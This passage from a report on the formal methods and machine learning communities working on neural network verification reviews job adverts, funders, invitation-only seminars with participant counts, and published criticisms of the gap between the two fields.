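Kwiatkowska sent two of the 2019 adverts. In *Postdoc positions on ERC project fun2model in 'strong' AI/verification at Oxford*, she offered three postdoctoral posts and two doctoral studentships. One postdoctoral researcher would work on guarantees for neural networks, including how likely they are to be robust. The studentships were on fairness and on reasoning about blame, for example whether an accident would have happened if a car had swerved. Her other advert, *Senior Research Associate in Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, was for a post much closer to ordinary machine learning. The third came from HRL Laboratories, an American research company offering internships and other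 jobs in formal methods applied to AI.

The 2026 advert, *Postdoctoral Fellow Position in the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University* (Liu, 2026), invited applicants from both communities most directly. Changliu Liu wanted someone to work on the safety of humanoid robots that rely on cameras and other sensors, and was particularly interested in people with backgrounds in formal methods, safe learning and control, or machine learning. She had organised VNN20 and spoken at WFVML, so this is a clear case of an organiser using the workshops' contacts to recruit. None of these messages shows who got the job.

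Other adverts for similar work went to formal methods readers. Schilling (2025), a founder of WOLVERINE, advertised posts at Aalborg University in *PhD and postdoc position in Verification of Neural Networks for Control*, which was sent to DMANET, the algorithms mailing list that also carried calls for SAIV. A programming languages association advertised *PhD position in verification of neuro-cyber-physical systems*, which required a strong background in logic, programming languages or theorem proving. ILLC, the Amsterdam logic institute, circulated an advert for a Leiden doctorate in formal methods for safe AI. A machine learning student could have done some of this work but was unlikely to see the adverts.

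### Public and private funders

Giacobbe and Lukina listed a talk by Nora Ammann of the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA) for SAIV in 2025. The talk let researchers hear from a possible funder, but the invitation is not evidence that ARIA funded anyone because of the symposium.

Kwiatkowska used the workshop list to find people for Oxford projects that already had funding. The European Research Council funded her five posts, and Innovate UK, Britain's innovation agency, funded the one on language processing.

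The US National Science Foundation has supported both sides of the field through individual awards, including early-career grants to Singh in 2023 and Zhang in 2026. Its Formal Methods in the Field programme pairs formal methods researchers with specialists in other subjects. Johnson's slides describe a project under this programme to verify neural networks that process medical images, with colleagues at Vanderbilt's engineering and medical centres.

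Private funders have also paid for work that combines the fields. King's College London (2025) advertised a post, funded by Open Philanthropy, to develop certified ways of monitoring language models through their internal activations. Most work at FoMLAS and WFVML is closer to the robustness of image classifiers.

### What would give a rate

The careers above cannot show how often people move between the communities, because these people are known for their success or their role in the competition. The rate also depends on the size of the field, since five known movers would be 10% of 50 people but only 1% of 500. Personal pages also leave out failed applications, and people who left research often have no page.

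A complete list from one laboratory, in Johnson's 2024 slides, is less selective. It gives employers for twelve former doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and research scientists, seven at universities and five at companies. Only one, Shafiul Chowdhury at Meta, had a job title that mentioned machine learning, although some of the others at companies may have done similar work. One in twelve is about 8%, but with so few people the underlying rate could be anywhere from below 1% to nearly 40%. Johnson's group also works close to control theory, so its former members may not be typical of formal methods researchers.

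A proper study of movement between the two communities would use university thesis records to find everyone who finished a doctorate on neural network verification between, say, 2018 and 2024. Two people working separately would assign each graduate a home community based on papers published before the degree, then classify each later employer by the group leader's publications. They would also record workshop appearances and the date of each job offer. If 10 of 200 graduates had moved to the other community, the estimate would be 5%, with an uncertainty range of about 3% to 9%.

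Career records would show what share of graduates moved between the two communities but not why, so the researchers would also need to ask every graduate where they first met the person who made the offer and whether a supervisor had introduced them. Graduates who had moved might be more likely to reply. If 40% of them answered and only 20% of the others did, a true rate of 5% would appear as 9.5% among the replies. The researchers could detect this error using the thesis records, which include the people who did not answer.

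## What participants say about the gap

Researchers have also written about how well the two communities know each other. Most of the opinions come from organisers of invitation-only seminars and from formal methods researchers who think contact has been poor.

### Invitation-only seminars

Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, hosts week-long, invitation-only seminars. Shonan Village Center, near Tokyo, hosts similar, slightly shorter meetings. Between 2017 and 2024, five events at the two centres aimed to bring formal methods together with machine learning, or with AI more broadly. Both centres publish participants' names, which the workshops' organisers do not. The table sorts these participants by home research community, using the same rough grouping as the earlier tables of speakers.

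| Seminar | Named | Formal methods | Machine learning | Control, robotics, security | Other AI or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dagstuhl, August 2017 | 33 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Dagstuhl, March 2018 | 41 | 28 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Dagstuhl, July 2022 | 30 | 17 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Shonan, October 2023 | 28 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Dagstuhl, September 2024 | 37 | 11 | 2 | 21 | 3 |

The share of machine learning researchers fell from about 30% in 2017 to almost nothing, probably in part because of who sent the invitations. Two of the four organisers in 2017, Andreas Krause and Xiaojin Zhu, were machine learning researchers, as was one of the four in 2018, Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind. None of the later organisers were. The subject also moved towards autonomous vehicles and robots, which drew in control and robotics researchers instead.

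According to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning and Formal Methods* (2017), the first seminar's organisers thought the two communities had "rarely intersected", and they planned the week to address this. They gave tutorials to establish a common vocabulary, including half a day on formal methods for machine learning researchers. They also put speakers from both communities in the same sessions, mixed the communities at every meal table, and randomly changed the seating for each meal.

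A week-long Dagstuhl seminar gives participants more chances to meet than a one-day workshop can. If 40 people sit at tables of eight and change places at random for ten meals, any two of them have about an 86% chance of sharing a table at least once. A week also leaves time to explain the basics before anyone discusses research, and the organisers can choose the mix of people. But only 30 or 40 people can come, mostly people the organisers have already heard of. A doctoral student can send a poster to a workshop but can't apply for a Dagstuhl seminar.

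One participant told the 2017 organisers that he had started a new research project as a direct result of the week. This is the plainest statement from any participant that one of these meetings changed his work, although it comes from the organisers' account. Others planned joint workshops at CAV, ICML and NeurIPS. Neither founder of FoMLAS, which first met seven months later, is on the list of participants. Martin Vechev is on the list, and he helped to organise WFVML at ICML five years later.

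The 2018 seminar ended a month before the first FoMLAS. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning and Model Checking Join Forces* (2018) lists eight "great challenges" its participants identified. The first is the safety verification of deep neural networks. Four others concern learned strategies and controllers, including guarantees for reinforcement learning and robot motion planning. The remaining three are program synthesis, explainable AI, and social and legal issues.

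Several attendees were building neural network verifiers. Rüdiger Ehlers had published an early verifier at a formal methods conference in 2017. Rudy Bunel, then at Oxford, and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Jonathan Uesato, who worked for Google and DeepMind in London, came from machine learning. So some of the field's main researchers from both communities had spent a week together before the first of these workshops.

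In Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning* (2022), the seminar's organisers still wrote that researchers in the two fields "rarely talk to each other". Their summary illustrates the problem. It lists Reluplex and its successors as apparently among the best solvers for analysing networks, and says that they handle a few thousand units at most. But α,β-CROWN, which came from machine learning, had won VNN-COMP in 2021, the year before the seminar. The summary was probably written before the seminar, since much of it is in the future tense and its newest reference dates from 2020. The "several collaboration projects" it mentions are therefore hopes rather than results. The seminar ended in Germany on 22 July, the day WFVML met in Baltimore, so nobody could attend all of both in person.

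### Working groups in 2023 and 2024

At Shonan, the participants split into four groups. Hasuo, Johnsen and Leucker (2023), in *Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI-based Autonomous Systems*, summarise what each discussed:

- **Specifications and ethics.** Human values are vague and formal specifications are precise. The group thought traffic rules were a good place to start, because they are already fairly well defined.
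- **Modular systems.** A self-driving car might use one network to see and another to plan. Proving things about each separately requires a statement of what the first promises the second, but the networks exchange long lists of numbers that have no agreed meaning.
- **Runtime assurance.** A monitor can block unsafe actions while a system runs, but its guarantees depend on simplified models of the surroundings, which may be wrong.
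- **Neuro-symbolic methods.** These combine networks with logical rules. The group's main problem was that people can't interpret what a network represents internally.

The runtime group also proposed bringing formal methods experts and machine learning researchers together through a shared platform or a COST action, a European scheme that pays for research networks. The proposal was sensible, but by the count above, nobody at the meeting worked mainly in machine learning, so the people it most needed to persuade were absent.

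The 2024 Dagstuhl seminar followed the one in 2018 and focused more narrowly on robots. Jansen, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods Join Forces for Reliable Autonomy*, report that the first half consisted of five tutorials and the second of discussions in eight working groups. Three groups worked on models of decision-making under uncertainty or on reinforcement learning. The others covered models of human behaviour, explanations, reliability, monitoring, and how to rank conflicting specifications. Sydney Katz and colleagues raised an open problem closer to neural network verification. They argued that verifiers need to handle larger networks, but that finding ways to state what those networks should do when the input is an image or ordinary language is equally important.

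Eleven people worked out a method for verifying controllers that turn camera images directly into a robot's movements. Existing verifiers can't cope with so many inputs. The group's plan was:

1. Train an encoder that reduces each image to a few numbers describing what matters for control, and ignores things like lighting.
2. Measure how far the encoder can be wrong, using a statistical method called conformal prediction.
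3. Learn how those few numbers change as the robot moves.
4. Verify the resulting small model with existing formal methods tools.

Conformal prediction checks errors on examples kept out of training. With 99 of these examples, the 95th smallest error is a margin that will cover a new example at least 95% of the time, provided it comes from the same source. Formal methods researchers would have to accept a final guarantee that is a probability and not a proof for every input. In return, they would get a problem small enough for their tools. The plan needs skills from both sides, and a group could work it out in several days but hardly in a 45-minute panel.

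The group included Christian Schilling, Lars Lindemann and Sara Magliacane. Two years later, in 2026, Schilling co-chaired SAIV, and Lindemann and Magliacane were among its five invited speakers. Anna Lukina and Eleonora Giunchiglia both gave talks at a Dagstuhl seminar in February 2025, and Giunchiglia spoke that July at SAIV, which Lukina co-chaired. Two of SAIV's three machine learning speakers in 2025 and 2026 had recently spent a week at a seminar with one of the chairs. The chairs may have known them already or invited them before the seminars, but the seminars seem a likely reason for the small increase in machine learning speakers at SAIV.

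At that 2025 seminar, which had 38 participants, the verification researchers said that their own field's work on machine learning concentrates too much on a few properties, whose practical use may not justify the effort (Belle, Benedikt and colleagues, *Logic and Neural Networks*, 2025). They wanted to reach out to machine learning researchers and regulators, with specification languages that non-experts could use and verifiers that scale to realistic networks. A second group, on combining verification with logical constraints, said that communicating across communities was still difficult.

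### Urban's criticism and her remedy

Caterina Urban of Inria said in her keynote *Abstract Domains for Machine Learning Verification* on 22 October 2024 that much of the formal methods community's research on verifying machine learning had progressed with "minimal dialogue and collaboration with the ML community" (Urban, 2024). She added that machine learning researchers often underappreciate the work. She used nearly the same words in another talk, *Formal Methods for Machine Learning*, in Poprad, Slovakia.

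To address the gap, Urban says formal methods researchers like herself should make their work more appealing to the machine learning community. The slides for her later talk, *Static Analyses for the Properties, Programs, and People of Tomorrow* (Urban, 2025), may show what she has in mind. In them she describes a "community shift" in her research, away from tools for formal methods experts and towards tools for people such as data scientists.

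One of these tools, which a machine learning researcher can use without caring about proofs, checks for data leakage, a common mistake in which test data influences training and makes a model look better than it is. Suppose the training values are 2, 4 and 6 and the test value is 10. Data scientists often rescale values to run from 0 to 1. If they rescale all four together, the training values become 0, 0.25 and 0.5, because the test value sets the top of the scale. If they split the data first, the training values become 0, 0.5 and 1. Urban's analysis checks the program for which rows of data can affect the training set and which can affect the test set, and reports leakage if the two groups overlap.

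Another tool explains a network's prediction by looking for a small set of inputs that fix it, whatever values the other inputs take. On one example from a small six-input network designed to warn pilots of runway overruns, a single input was enough. Interval arithmetic, the loose method from the toy example, could prove this only for a set of three inputs. A tighter verifier can therefore give a shorter explanation, which gives people outside formal methods a reason to want one.

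Her slides also suggest why machine learning researchers might not be impressed. She tested whether changing certain inputs could ever alter a network's prediction. On a network with 80 ReLUs, the analysis covered 61% of the possible inputs in about ten and a half hours. With 1,280 ReLUs, it covered none in 13 hours. When she limited the question to 1% of the inputs, it finished in three and a half hours. More conversation would not remove these limits, though it might help researchers choose questions for which small networks or small input regions are enough.

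People who try the tools also meet more ordinary obstacles. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), an experience report, describes the substantial effort needed to install verifiers, connect them to a network and find enough computing power. It also notes that the tools focus on classification networks, though many controllers output a number, such as a steering angle.

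### A divide over languages

Three months after Urban's keynote, Cordeiro and colleagues published a paper arguing that neural network verification is a programming language challenge. They wrote that the divide between programming language and machine learning research is "still awaiting resolution". They credited VNN-COMP with helping to consolidate the verification community, but described training and verification as parallel pipelines with no reliable connection.

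Participants describe a technical problem. Both communities assume that one can train a network for a property and then verify the same property, but the two versions can differ. Suppose a network is trained to keep its output nearly the same when its input changes slightly. It scores a picture 0.51 for "cat" and 0.49 for "dog", and a slight alteration to the picture swaps the scores. Each score has changed by only 0.02, so the training objective is nearly satisfied, but the answer has changed from cat to dog, and a verifier checking that the answer stays the same would report a violation.

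Encoding inputs as numbers causes a similar mismatch. A designer may encode "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, but verifiers usually allow any value in between, so a counterexample might depend on an input of 0.97, which could never occur.

Cordeiro and colleagues would like a single language in which people write a property once, and a compiler that turns it into both a training objective and a query for a verifier. Vehicle, a prototype some of them built, already does part of this. In the long run, they would prefer to write the whole machine learning pipeline in a language whose types can express such properties. They admit that this would be an "uphill battle" against established Python tools, and for now they suggest connecting existing tools through precisely defined interfaces.

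Cordeiro and colleagues' plan depends on machine learning researchers changing how they work, whereas Urban wants formal methods researchers to offer something that machine learning researchers already want. Her plan looks easier to carry out. VNN-LIB 2.0 has since dealt with some of Cordeiro and colleagues' complaints about file formats. But they give only a couple of sentences to certified training, the machine learning community's main answer to the same problem, saying that it usually handles a limited range of properties and that someone should investigate how it fits in. All eleven authors came from formal methods or neighbouring fields, and a co-author from certified training would probably have written that part differently.

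### Weighing the opinions

Organisers have a reason to call the gap wide before a seminar, to justify holding it, and to say afterwards that the seminar narrowed it. The 2017 organisers did both on the same page. The repeated complaints about the gap in 2017, 2022 and 2024 are therefore weaker evidence of a lack of progress than they look. The organisers of WFVML's planned third edition made a similar complaint in a proposal where they also had to justify a meeting.

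Urban had less to gain from exaggerating, since she was criticising her own community to its members. She also had unusually good contacts among machine learning researchers. Her slides include work from WFVML in 2022, and she has attended two of the Dagstuhl seminars. Her career is therefore a counterexample to "minimal dialogue", but it also means that she knew how machine learning researchers received the work.

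The counts of joint papers support her claim about collaboration. "Minimal" understates how much the two fields read each other's work, since Wu and colleagues clearly knew the machine learning literature and several formal methods groups took posters to the first WFVML. The evidence on appreciation is mixed. Those groups got no contributed talks at the workshop, but NeurIPS and other machine learning conferences have since accepted work by formal methods researchers such as Gagandeep Singh.

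No one from either community seems to have published a reply to Urban, and there seems to be no survey of participants. The closest thing to an assessment from machine learning is the 2017 summary, because Krause and Zhu shared responsibility for it, but it predates the workshops.

The opinions that would matter most are those of machine learning researchers who work on robustness and have never attended one of these workshops. They may not know that the workshops exist, or they may have looked at the programme and found nothing for them. Organisers would need better publicity in the first case and a different programme in the second. Surveying attendees would miss these researchers, so a useful survey would have to start from researchers who have published certified robustness papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.
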